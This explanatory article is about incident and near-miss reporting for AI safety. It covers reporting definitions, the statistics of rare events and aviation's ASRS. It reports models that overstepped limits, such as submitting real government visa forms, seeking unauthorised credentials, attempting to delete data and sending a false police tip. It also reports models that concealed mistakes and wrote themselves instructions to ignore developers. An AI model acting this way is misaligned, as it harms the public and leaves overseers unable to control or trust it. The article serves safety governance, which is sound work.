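# Incident and near-miss reporting as shared data for AI safety

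## What incidents, near misses and shared records are

Incident reporting means writing down what went wrong, or nearly did, and passing the account to people who can use it. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have had such systems for decades. They are new in artificial intelligence (AI), and companies, regulators and researchers do not yet agree on what belongs in them.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a recent close call. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was testing a model on filling in a practice copy of a US visa application. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there, 20 times across May and August 2026. The department processed none of the applications and said its systems were never compromised.

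### From hazard to accident

Safety researchers place such events on a sequence. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses a version for AI that starts with a hazard, a condition of the system that could lead to harm. Here the hazard was presumably a model inclined to work around obstacles when it should have stopped, together with an open connection to live websites. A hazard can exist for a long time without causing anything. It becomes a "situation" when the system meets surroundings that can trigger it, such as a page that will not load. If an event follows that could have done harm but did not, it is a near miss. If it did do harm, it is a "harm event", or in everyday language an accident. If a consular officer had opened a file on a real person because of one of those forms, this would have been a harm event.

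Sources disagree about where "incident" sits on this sequence. Wei and Heim apply the word to both near misses and harm events, as do the editors of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, who include any alleged "near harm event". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) reserves the word for events that led to harm. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a second OECD category, the hazard, for events that could plausibly lead to an incident. An OECD hazard is therefore an event, whereas Wei and Heim use the word for a standing condition. Two entries in the OECD's public monitor show how it separates incidents from hazards. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) concerns harm that developers had already suffered. *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from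 Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) is classed as a hazard, although the only event was a company's warning.

US agencies have recently defined a type of incident that does not require harm. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is voluntary guidance from the federal standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA); "super intelligence" is the current administration's term for advanced AI. The guidance covers agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own with software tools. It defines a control incident as a significant action that nobody instructed and that compromises the limits an operator has placed on the task, or the operator's oversight of it, even if nobody outside the company is affected. If an attacker tricked the agent into the action, the action counts as instructed and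 falls outside the definition. Five months earlier, *AI Incident Management*, by two NIST staff members (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), had sketched only two categories, attacks on AI systems and harm resulting from their use or malfunction. The visa applications would not have fitted either category very well, but they look to Hoefer much like a control incident.

So the same event is a near miss to someone counting injuries and an incident to someone counting broken limits. The following definitions cover both uses. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, or crossed a limit set for it. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not, through luck or because a safeguard worked. An accident is an incident that did harm. Under these definitions, the visa applications are an incident without harm, and would have been a near miss if a network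 filter had stopped the model from reaching the live site. But laws and databases keep their own definitions, and a count of "AI incidents" means little unless readers know which definition it is based on.

One practical reason to record events in which nobody got hurt is that they are much more common than events that cause harm. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none, and another estimate that puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harm events. Nobody knows whether AI follows hospital proportions, but if it does even roughly, a record restricted to accidents leaves out most of the evidence. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that mature high-risk industries look for near misses systematically, and that no widely adopted system does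 so for AI.

### Learning and accountability

People build reporting systems for two purposes, learning and accountability. Learning means finding out what failed so that others can prevent it from happening again. Accountability means establishing who was responsible for a harm and making them correct it or pay for it. Both depend on the same facts, but Wei and Heim, who reviewed reporting in nine US industries, found that a single system rarely serves both.

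Companies can have an incentive to leave the most useful details out of a report. Suppose an engineer discovers that a model has been bypassing a safeguard for two months. Other companies would learn most from a candid account of when the team first had a hint, which warnings it set aside, and why the safeguard didn't work. Hoefer notes that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same details to show what the company knew and when. If the recipient of the report can also impose a fine, the company's lawyers have a strong reason to shorten it or to ask whether it has to be sent at all.

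This conflict affects most design choices. A system meant for learning tends to accept voluntary reports, protect the people who make them, and be run by a body that has no power to punish. Aviation's confidential system, for example, sends its reports to NASA instead of the regulator. A system meant for accountability tends to make reporting compulsory and send the reports to a regulator. Anonymity encourages people to come forward but leaves an investigator with nobody to question.

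Accountability may matter as much as learning. Kesari (2023), cited by Wei and Heim, found that US state laws requiring companies to report data breaches to the state's attorney general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. This may be because firms took more care when they had to disclose breaches. A system designed only for learning would not put that pressure on them. Wei and Heim suggest running separate systems for the two purposes, which works only if what a company tells the learning system does not reach the accountability system.

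### Who reports, and to whom

A report is mandatory when a law requires it. The reporting threshold is the severity or type of event that triggers this duty, and most thresholds in the European Union and California are met only once harm has occurred (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026, *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*). Events below the threshold enter the record only if someone reports them voluntarily. In September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, voluntarily disclosed six incidents in which its models had, among other things, concealed mistakes and sought credentials they were not authorised to use. A research lead at the company said that no industry-wide standard for disclosure existed (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Without such a standard, a company that discloses incidents voluntarily also decides which ones to leave out.

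A report can be public or confidential whether or not it is compulsory. Anthropic reported the visa applications both publicly and privately. Its public report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), names none of the organisations involved, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems and partly at their request. For the same reasons, it gives less detail than the company would otherwise have given. Anthropic separately notified each agency and briefed the White House. A State Department official disclosed that the form was a visa application and that the model had submitted one in May and 19 in August, according to Aydogan's *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (2026). Without that disclosure, outsiders would have known only that a model had submitted "a sensitive form".

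*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides the Frontier Model Forum presented at a NIST workshop in May 2026, distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing, which people often confuse. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Incident reporting is a formal notice that a company sends to a designated authority within a set period after an event, as when a developer files a form with a state office because a model contributed to a death. The information mostly travels one way. Information sharing goes on continuously and in several directions among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, to help them learn collectively and prevent incidents. For example, a developer might warn its competitors about a new way to defeat safeguards.

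The distinction matters for near misses. In a longer brief of the same title, the Frontier Model Forum argues that they generally belong in voluntary sharing, because a broad duty to report would make serious cases hard to find among trivial ones and make companies wary of sharing information with one another. A broad duty would bind the companies behind that argument. Dixon and Frase, whose work for a Georgetown University research centre Sidhu and colleagues discuss, want mandatory reporting to include near misses. The worry about volume is fair, especially for an office with few staff. But if a near miss is shared only among a handful of companies, nobody else can learn from it or count it.

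### Why developers want rare failures

Developers can also use these records for purposes that have little to do with regulators. The Forum's information-sharing agreement expressly allows members to use what they share to generate training examples for known safety gaps and to design evaluations.

Training adjusts a model to reduce its average error over a very large set of examples. A situation that makes up one example in 100,000 barely affects that average, so a model can keep handling it badly while its overall scores improve. To fix the weakness, the developer needs many examples of that particular situation, either taken from records or constructed as variations on a few real cases. Ordinary data contains too few. Gomez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations that found severe "disempowerment potential", roughly the potential to undermine a user's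 own judgement or agency, in fewer than 1 in 1,000. Cases in which a model leaves its practice environment and files papers with a government are probably much rarer.

Evaluation, the testing of a model before and after release, needs realistic tests. Testers can only write tests for failures they have thought of, and Sidhu and colleagues stress that deployment produces failures that earlier assessments did not anticipate. For example, testers may not think to ask what a model will do when a mock government form does not load. Once it is on record that a model went looking for the real form, anyone can break a mock form on purpose and check whether the next model does the same.

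Evaluation also needs an estimate of how often a failure occurs in real use. The more heavily a collection leans towards failures, the better it is for training, but it cannot be used to estimate frequency unless somebody also knows how much uneventful use took place around those failures.

### Exposure and underreporting

Exposure is the amount of use over which events are counted: miles for cars, flights for aircraft, conversations or hours of work for AI systems. Without it, a count cannot be converted into a rate. Underreporting is the share of real events that never enter the record because nobody noticed or reported them. An invented example shows how much the two can matter. Developer A's agents work 10 million hours in a year, and A reports 40 incidents. Developer B's agents work 1 million hours, and B reports 12. Suppose A's record misses 80% of its actual incidents and B's misses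 20%.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 40 | 12 |
| Exposure (million agent hours) | 10 | 1 |
| Reported incidents per million hours | 4 | 12 |
| Underreporting | 80% | 20% |
| Real incidents | 200 | 15 |
| Real incidents per million hours | 20 | 15 |

A looks worse by raw count, but after dividing by exposure, B looks three times as bad as A. Correcting for underreporting makes A look worse again. The real rate is the number of reports divided by the product of exposure and the share of events that are recorded. For A, this is 40 / (10 × 0.2) = 20. A company that improves its monitoring will therefore see its reported rate rise even if its models behave exactly as before.

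A company can measure exposure, but underreporting is harder to measure because the events are missing from the record. In aviation, a study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the US regulator's systems. For AI there are only hints. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents, so a record built from the monitors alone could have missed more than a third. Hoefer describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, which the company did not detect until late September. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has collected 44 cases of agents acting against their users' clear intentions. In *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, its researchers say they cannot rule out much more severe cases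 that companies failed to report or catch.

Incidents can also be hard to count. The 20 visa applications might be one incident or 20, and Sidhu and colleagues list the treatment of repeated failures among the field's unsolved problems. One of OpenAI's six incidents in September consisted of 27 separate summaries in which a model had written instructions to itself, including instructions to ignore messages from developers.

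### The records that exist

Automated vehicles have the longest official incident record. US regulators require companies to report certain crashes, and a crash on a public road is hard to miss. California also collected disengagement reports from companies testing self-driving cars. A disengagement occurs when automated driving is switched off because of a failure or because the test driver had to take over. These reports are closer to a record of near misses, although a cautious driver may take over when no accident was about to happen.

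For other AI systems, much of the public record consists of databases that editors or software compile from press reports, sometimes with submissions from the public. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor are the best known. They cover many kinds of systems, depend on what journalists chose to report, and include no measure of exposure. The remaining source is developers' own accounts, such as those from Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers hold the logs and can describe in detail what a model did, and they are often the only witnesses to events in their own testing.

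## How many failures a record must hold: the statistics of rare events

A record with no serious events is weak evidence of safety unless it covers a very large number of hours. Suppose a system causes harmful events independently of one another, at a constant true rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in n hours is then e^(−λn). That chance is 37% when λn is 1, so a clean record would be unsurprising, and it drops to 5% when λn reaches about 3. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, there would be less than a 5% chance of a clean record, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper limit on the rate. An agent that has worked 1 million hours without harming anyone may still cause up to three harmful events per million hours.

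Drug researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that no patient in a trial has had. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact limit for n patients as the risk π that solves (1 − π)^n = 0.05. For 30 patients without a side effect, the exact limit is 9.5%, and the rule of three gives 10%.

### How far a car has to drive

The best-known application to AI is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the US research institute RAND. Traffic in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have no higher a death rate, a company would have to drive them 3 / (1.09 per 100 million), or about 275 million miles, without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour around the clock would need 12.5 years. A separate commentary,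 *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Kalra, 2016), pointed out that 10,000 cars could do it in six weeks. This is awkward for a regulator, because the miles needed to justify a large deployment would mostly have to come from a large deployment.

And 275 million miles is the best case, in which nobody dies. Once failures occur, the number of failures decides how precisely anyone can know the rate. With x events, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96/√x of the estimate, so a margin of 20% takes 96 events and a margin of 10% takes about 384. Showing that one rate is lower than another takes more events still, as the figures from Kalra and Paddock illustrate:

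| Miles needed to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

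Even these figures are optimistic, because they treat the human rate as fixed and known. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. For crashes, Kalra and Paddock set an estimated true rate of 382 beside the 190 that people report, so a car company that logged every scrape would look twice as bad as human drivers while crashing just as often. (The crash rates that driverless fleets have actually recorded come later, with the crash reports.)

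The table also shows why people want to count milder events. Crashes are 174 times as common as deaths, so the miles needed shrink by the same factor. But estimating the death rate from the crash rate takes a further step.

### What near misses add

The accident rate equals the near-miss rate times p, the chance that an event of that kind becomes an accident.

Suppose a company's agents work 10 million hours and try 400 times to delete live customer data, and a permission check stops them each time. The margin of error on 400 events is 1.96/√400, or about 10%, so the company knows that its near-miss rate is 40 per million hours, give or take 4. Its engineers think that about 1 in 300 such attempts would get past the check, but they also find 1 in 100 or 1 in 900 plausible. The estimated accident rate is then 0.13 per million hours, with a range from 0.04 to 0.4. Combining the two uncertainties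 (they add as squares on a logarithmic scale) gives a factor of 3.01 in either direction. With 4,000 near misses instead of 400, the factor would still be about 3. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from p, the chance that an attempt gets past the check, and recording more near misses does not reduce it.

To estimate p within a factor of three from its own record, the company would need about five real accidents. But the near misses would then cancel out of the estimated accident rate. If A accidents happened alongside the 400 near misses, the estimate is (400/n) × (A/400) = A/n, which the company could have calculated without the near misses. Near misses help estimate the absolute rate of accidents only if knowledge of p comes from somewhere else, such as a larger or older record, an engineering analysis of the safeguard, or a measure of how close each near miss came to being an accident.

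Attempt counts are much better at showing change. If attempts fall from 400 to 300 over equal exposure, the drop is nearly four times what chance would typically produce. The expected number of accidents would fall from 1.3 to 1, too small a change to detect. This comparison works only if p stays the same. An update that halves the number of attempts but makes the remaining ones more likely to get past the check could lead to fewer recorded attempts and more accidents.

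### Whether small events share causes with large ones

A stable p is plausible if minor and major events have the same causes. Safety managers have assumed they do since 1931, when H. W. Heinrich, a pioneer of accident prevention, published a ratio that still appears as a triangle in training slides. He estimated that of 330 workplace accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and 1 causes a major injury. If the causes are the same, reducing the number of no-injury accidents should reduce the number of major injuries in proportion.

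The evidence behind the ratio is poor. Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, compared all four editions of Heinrich's book and found that the description of the 330 accidents kept changing. In the first edition they "all have the same cause", in the second they are only similar, and in the third they also involve the same person, with no new data to explain the revisions. The original files are lost. Heinrich counted any injury reported to an insurer as "major", which in practice meant most injuries needing more than first aid. People who put a death at the top of the triangle are therefore using a different ratio from his. Manuele gives the example of a construction worker who backs into an open hole on the tenth floor. Under the ratio, this worker would have a 10 in 11 chance of escaping injury.

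Manuele's better argument against proportional reduction uses US workers' compensation claims. Claims under $2,000 fell the most between 1999 and 2003. The fall was about a third as large for claims of $10,000 to $50,000 and about a fifth as large for claims above $50,000, so whatever employers were doing about small accidents worked less well on big ones.

A much larger study suggests that small accidents do carry some information about big ones. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, followed 27,446 US mines over 13 years and tested whether a mine's less serious events in one year predicted a death there in the next. When they analyzed each type of event separately, each permanently disabling injury was associated with 6.6 times the odds of a death, and each reportable event without injury with 8% higher odds. After they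 controlled for hours worked and the other types of event, the 6.6 fell to 1.37 and the 8% to 2%, and ordinary injuries no longer predicted deaths. Most of the apparent predictive power had come from exposure, since big mines have more events of every kind, including deaths.

The events without injury kept a little predictive power when ordinary injuries lost theirs. When nobody is hurt, US mines must report only certain events, including roof falls, unplanned explosions and hoist failures, which are the kinds of events that kill miners. Manuele likewise concedes that frequent accidents may predict severe ones where a high-energy source is present. A near miss is probably most useful for predicting an accident when the same mechanism could cause both. By that standard, an agent's blocked attempt to get someone's password is a better warning of a serious security incident than any number of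 badly formatted reports.

Airline data seem at first to contradict the idea that non-fatal events indicate the risk of fatal ones. In the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang compared major US carriers' rates of non-fatal events from January 1990 to March 1996 with the risk that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight would die. All the correlations were negative, from −0.10 for incidents to −0.34 for serious accidents, so airlines with more non-fatal events had, if anything, a lower risk of death.

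The negative signs of the correlations mean little, because fatal crashes were so rare that each airline's death rate was mostly luck. The older national carriers had 15 accidents with passenger deaths from 1987 to 1996. If the comparison included ten airlines, a correlation would have to be above about 0.63 or below about -0.63 before chance became an unlikely explanation. Still, the figures rule out treating a ranking of airlines by minor incidents as a ranking by risk of death.

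### Extrapolating from how close the calls were

Extreme value methods are meant to work without p. Analysts record how close each event came to disaster, fit a curve to the closest ones, and extend the curve to the point of disaster. Hydrologists estimate floods higher than any on record in this way. In *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*, Songchitruksa and Tarko applied the method to road junctions, estimating right-angle collisions from ordinary traffic without using crash records. The method assumes that the process is smooth enough for the curve to continue past the most extreme observation, as *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) explains.

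Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, tried this on five junctions in Leeds. They simulated an hour of traffic at each junction five times, with cars driven by a model trained on human driving. For every conflict, they computed the time-to-collision, the seconds left before two vehicles would hit if neither changed speed or direction. They flipped its sign, so that larger numbers meant more danger and zero meant a crash. Then they chose a threshold u, typically around −1.5 seconds, and fitted a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard curve with scale σ and shape ξ, to everything beyond it. Under this curve, the chance of a crash is (1 − ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ). They scaled that up from the hours simulated to a year to get a crash frequency.

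Fitting each run separately and averaging the results gave five predictions, all within the 95% range of the real crash rate. This test is lenient, because a junction with three crashes in three years has a range of 0.21 to 2.92 crashes a year, so predictions 14 times apart could both pass. When one curve was fitted to the five runs combined, only three junctions passed, and at one junction the prediction fell from 1.79 crashes a year to 0.01. At another, the combined curve has a negative shape parameter and ends about 0.2 seconds short of a collision, which implies that crashes are impossible there, although police had recorded two in three years.

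Counting the crashes inside the simulation gave far worse estimates. At the junction with the most real crashes, 2.67 a year, the simulated cars crashed at a rate equivalent to 47,304 a year. The driving model's training data presumably contained many close calls and hardly any crashes, so the model could imitate only the close calls.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a substitute for time-to-collision that applies to language models. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still comply once in 10,000 tries. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability. It measures how close a query is to causing a failure, even if it has never yet caused one.

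The forecast concerns the worst query among n, the one with the highest elicitation probability. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 10^−6, and the top 0.1% at least 10^−4. Going from the worst query in 100 to the worst in 1,000 then shrinks the exponent by a third. Jones and colleagues found that each further tenfold increase tends to shrink it by the same fraction, so the worst of 10,000 queries should have an exponent of about −2.7 (a 0.2% chance that the model complies) and the worst of 100,000 about −1.8 (1.7%). In their notation, the score −log(−log p), where p is now the elicitation probability, rises in a straight line with log n. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test.

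They tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so the remaining forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, against 34% for the extreme value forecasts, and underestimating is the more dangerous mistake before a release. In a smaller and more realistic test, where they sampled whole answers repeatedly, the average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5.

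The method assumes that the tail is well behaved and that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones. Jones and colleagues did not test the method on queries from a different distribution, and people who attack a model change their queries as they learn what works. The method also covers only behaviours that somebody has defined in advance, so it misses surprises like the visa applications.

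Reports should therefore record how close each near miss came to an accident, which at least permits an extrapolation, whereas a count alone leaves p unknown. For cars, hard braking is one such measure. For an AI agent, the measure might be how often the model repeats the action when engineers replay the situation a thousand times. Such replays are also a first step towards the tests that a later section describes.

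### Why the number of reports can double

So far the calculations have assumed that every event reaches the record. In practice, the number of reports is the number of true events, times the chance that somebody detects an event, times the chance that whoever detects it files a report. The underreporting share used earlier combines the last two factors, and it helps to separate them, because monitoring affects one and law and incentives affect the other. In this invented example, a company files 20 reports in the first year and 40 in the second:

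| | True events | Chance of detection | Chance of filing | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 40% | 50% | 20 |
| Second year, if failures doubled | 200 | 40% | 50% | 40 |
| Second year, if monitoring improved | 100 | 80% | 50% | 40 |
| Second year, if a law made filing compulsory | 100 | 40% | 100% | 40 |
| Second year, if failures fell while monitoring and filing improved | 80 | 80% | 62.5% | 40 |

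Doubling the exposure at an unchanged failure rate would also produce the second row. The last row is plausible. Barnett and Wang note that major US airlines had twice as many reported incidents and accidents per 100,000 flights in the mid-1980s as in the early 1970s, although the risk of death had fallen by a factor of three. They do not say why, but either more diligent reporting or a real rise in minor trouble with unrelated causes would explain it.

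According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators' guidance advises companies against estimating how common a side effect is from the rate of voluntary reports. The regulators prefer applying the rule of three to the patients in the trials, even though this can make a side effect look more common than it is.

A company can estimate what share of events it detects if it has two independent ways of finding them. Suppose automated monitors catch 60 events, staff notice 40, and 24 appear on both lists. The monitors caught 24 of the 40 events that staff noticed, or 60%, which suggests that their 60 events are 60% of a total of about 100. This total is too low if some events are hard for both monitors and staff to see, and a model that conceals its mistakes would produce such events. The company can also plant artificial incidents and count how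 many the monitors find, but these may be easier to spot than real ones.

Imperfect detection also weakens the zero-event bound. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells medical reviewers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked when a study claims "no serious adverse effects". The upper limit becomes 3 divided by the product of the exposure, the chance of detecting an event and the chance of filing a report on it. If a fifth of events reach the record, 10 million hours with no recorded events count as 2 million.

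Fatal car crashes are almost always recorded, but miles accumulate slowly. Language models process billions of queries a day, according to Jones and colleagues, but their failures often go unrecorded. If every failure were recorded, a day with a billion queries and no recorded failures would put the failure rate below 3 per billion. If only 1 in 10,000 failures were recorded, the same day would put the rate only below 3 per 100,000.

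### Combining companies and versions

Sharing data looks like an easy way to get more exposure. If three companies each have 1 million hours without an event, each can claim a rate of at most three events per million hours. Pooling their 3 million hours lowers that limit to one per million.

The smaller number, however, applies to the average rate over all the pooled hours. Suppose company A contributes 9 million hours without an event and company B contributes 1 million. The pooled upper limit is 0.3 events per million hours. But B's systems could be causing 3 events per million hours and A's none, and the average would still be 0.3. B learns nothing about its own product from A's hours unless the two products fail for the same reasons and at similar rates.

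Data can show a difference in safety between companies only if there are enough failures to compare. In the airline study, USAir flew 19% of the older carriers' flights in 1987–1996 and had 53% of their losses, counting each accident by the share of passengers killed. Its death risk was about five times that of the others combined. Yet if all the carriers had been equally safe, one would have had a share that large about 11% of the time, so Barnett and Wang could not reject equal safety. In the decade before, USAir's risk had been about a fifth of the others'. Chance seems a fair explanation, but with 15 accidents, a considerable real difference could also have gone undetected. The comparison gets harder as flying gets safer. Worldwide, the risk of death per boarding was down to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Steady Improvement*. For AI companies,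 the case for pooling data has to rest mainly on how similarly the products are engineered. It is reasonable to treat two products as alike if they are built on the same underlying model and have similar tools and permissions, but not to treat two agents as alike merely because both write code.

An update raises the same problem within one company, since the old version and the new one are in effect two systems. One way to handle it is to multiply the old exposure by a weight w, from 0 for a completely new system to 1 for an unchanged one. For example, a car fleet might have driven 300 million miles on its old software and 10 million on the new, with no deaths on either. If w is 1, the upper limit on the death rate is 3/310 million, or 0.97 deaths per 100 million miles, just below the human figure of 1.09. If w is 0.5 the limit is 1.9, and if w is 0 it is 30. Since w can't be estimated from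 a record with no deaths, it has to be based on what the update changed and on how the new version performs in situations that the old one handled.

A reset seems to matter less for a popular language model, because the new version can match its predecessor's exposure within weeks. But some failures, like the false tip to the Philadelphia police, take months to surface. When a company replaces its models every few months, a good part of the record on each version arrives after the next one is in use.

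## What reporting systems in aviation and other industries show

The best-known reporting system in aviation collects accounts of things that nearly went wrong and passes them to people who can fix the cause. A single good report can be enough for that purpose. The system does not measure how safe flying is. Other industries have copied it for decades, with mixed results.

### A warning that stayed inside one airline

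On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountain in Virginia. All 92 people on board died, according to Hooey (2021), in *Aviation Safety Reporting System*.

Investigators found that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and had narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's paper *ASRS: The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* says the United pilots discovered their error after landing and told their company, which warned all its pilots. Airlines had no system for warning each other. According to the pilots' association AOPA, United had reported the near miss, but the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), said it didn't know what to do with the information.

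In 1975 the FAA set up a national programme and promised not to punish most people who reported to it. Reynard (1992), in *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, writes that people in aviation were soon wary of giving sensitive information to the agency that enforces the rules. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which does research and cannot punish pilots, to receive the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on April 15, 1976. The FAA pays for it and NASA runs it.

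### What a pilot gets for reporting

A pilot who misreads a clearance and climbs through an assigned altitude breaks a federal rule. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes two protections for pilots who report such violations to NASA. The FAA may not use the report, or anything derived from it, in an enforcement action. If the FAA learns of the violation from someone else, such as a controller, it can still make a finding against the pilot. But it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if the pilot proves that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it. This second protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent, did not reveal a lack of competence, and is the first the FAA has found against the pilot in five years.

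Reports of crimes and accidents get no protection. NASA forwards reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, the independent body that investigates crashes. It leaves the names in both kinds of report. ASRS thus separates learning from accountability largely by outcome. A report of an honest mistake that hurt nobody goes to researchers, but it goes to investigators if the same mistake ends in a crash.

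The reporter's name is on a strip at the top of the form. While NASA has the strip, an analyst can phone the reporter with questions. NASA then makes the report anonymous. It stamps the strip and sends it back without keeping a copy, removes other identifying details from the report, and eventually destroys the original. The returned strip is then the only proof of who filed the report. The FAA knows of no breach of confidentiality while NASA has run the system.

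### How a report becomes an alert

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how two analysts, typically former pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen each report within five working days. They combine reports of the same event into one record. If a report points to a hazard that still exists, they remove the identifying details and alert whoever is responsible for the hazard. They send alert bulletins for urgent cases and "for your information" notices for others, and NASA discusses some cases with the FAA in a monthly call. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, analysts choose less than 20% of reports for full coding and entry into the public database.

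Most alerts are about mundane things. In 2023 one concerned confusing markings on a taxiway at Los Angeles airport, and the airport agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge. Another concerned two charts that showed aircraft circling in different directions at the same holding point, and the FAA agreed to correct them. NASA has no authority to order such changes, so they happen only if the recipient of the alert acts on it.

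ASRS received about 400 reports a month when it began and 8,841 a month in 2023. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) reports that by April 2026 ASRS generally received more than 10,000 a month and had received more than 2.3 million in total. In February 2026 NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, about one for every 250 reports.

Alerts have not kept pace with reports. By about 2002, NASA had issued roughly 4,000 alerts on 558,000 reports, or one for every 140. Since then it has issued about one for every 420. Many of the extra reports probably describe hazards that NASA already knew about, and airlines now forward copies from their own internal programmes, so the drop does not necessarily mean that NASA has got worse at learning from reports. Staffing may also be part of the explanation. Linda Connell, who directed ASRS until early 2018, told InvestigateWest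 that its funding had been flat since 1997 while the number of reports was breaking records. An AI reporting system with easy filing but no money for analysts would have the same problem much sooner, because software can file reports too.

### What the reports cannot show

NASA warns users of its *ASRS Database Online* that it does not verify reports. According to the FAA, even senior pilots' estimates of how far a plane dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder data. Some people report mainly to protect themselves after breaking a rule, and others don't report because they have never heard of the system. The FAA therefore considers the reports good for identifying hazards but advises against using them to work out trends or how common different events are. According to SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, users still commonly treat the data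 as statistically valid.

The number of incident reports can change for reasons other than safety. Reports to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) fell by 39% from 2019 to 2020, presumably because the pandemic grounded much of the fleet. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, air traffic controllers began sending fewer reports to ASRS once they had their own programme. The cause of a smaller drop in 2025 is less clear. Monthly reports to the Air Charter Safety Foundation's programme for charter and business aviation fell from 210 in January to 146 in June, while regulatory violations fell from six to none (AIN, 2025). Flying might have become safer, or winter weather might have inflated the January figure. The foundation cautioned that employees might simply have been reporting less, which AIN considers more likely because ASRS volumes stayed high.

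NASA also tried to measure rates directly, by surveying pilots about how often they had experienced particular events instead of waiting for them to volunteer reports. *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009) reports that reviewers concluded nobody should use the results to measure rates or trends. One question asked how often pilots had landed while another aircraft was on the runway or crossing it. The National Academies found that 240 pilots had reported a total of 928 such landings, and that 20 of them accounted for more than half. One pilot claimed 100. The answers clustered on round numbers, which suggests that people were guessing.

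### Whether reporting has reduced harm

NASA calls the number of accidents that ASRS has prevented "unknowable", so the case for the system rests on changes traceable to it. One is the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which drew considerably on ASRS reports and bans non-essential tasks and conversation during the critical phases of a flight. Flying became far safer over the same decades, but aircraft, instruments and training also improved. Comparing accident rates before and after other countries launched similar systems (Britain in 1982, Canada in 1985, Brazil in 1997) would probably reveal only an enormous effect, because fatal crashes are so rare.

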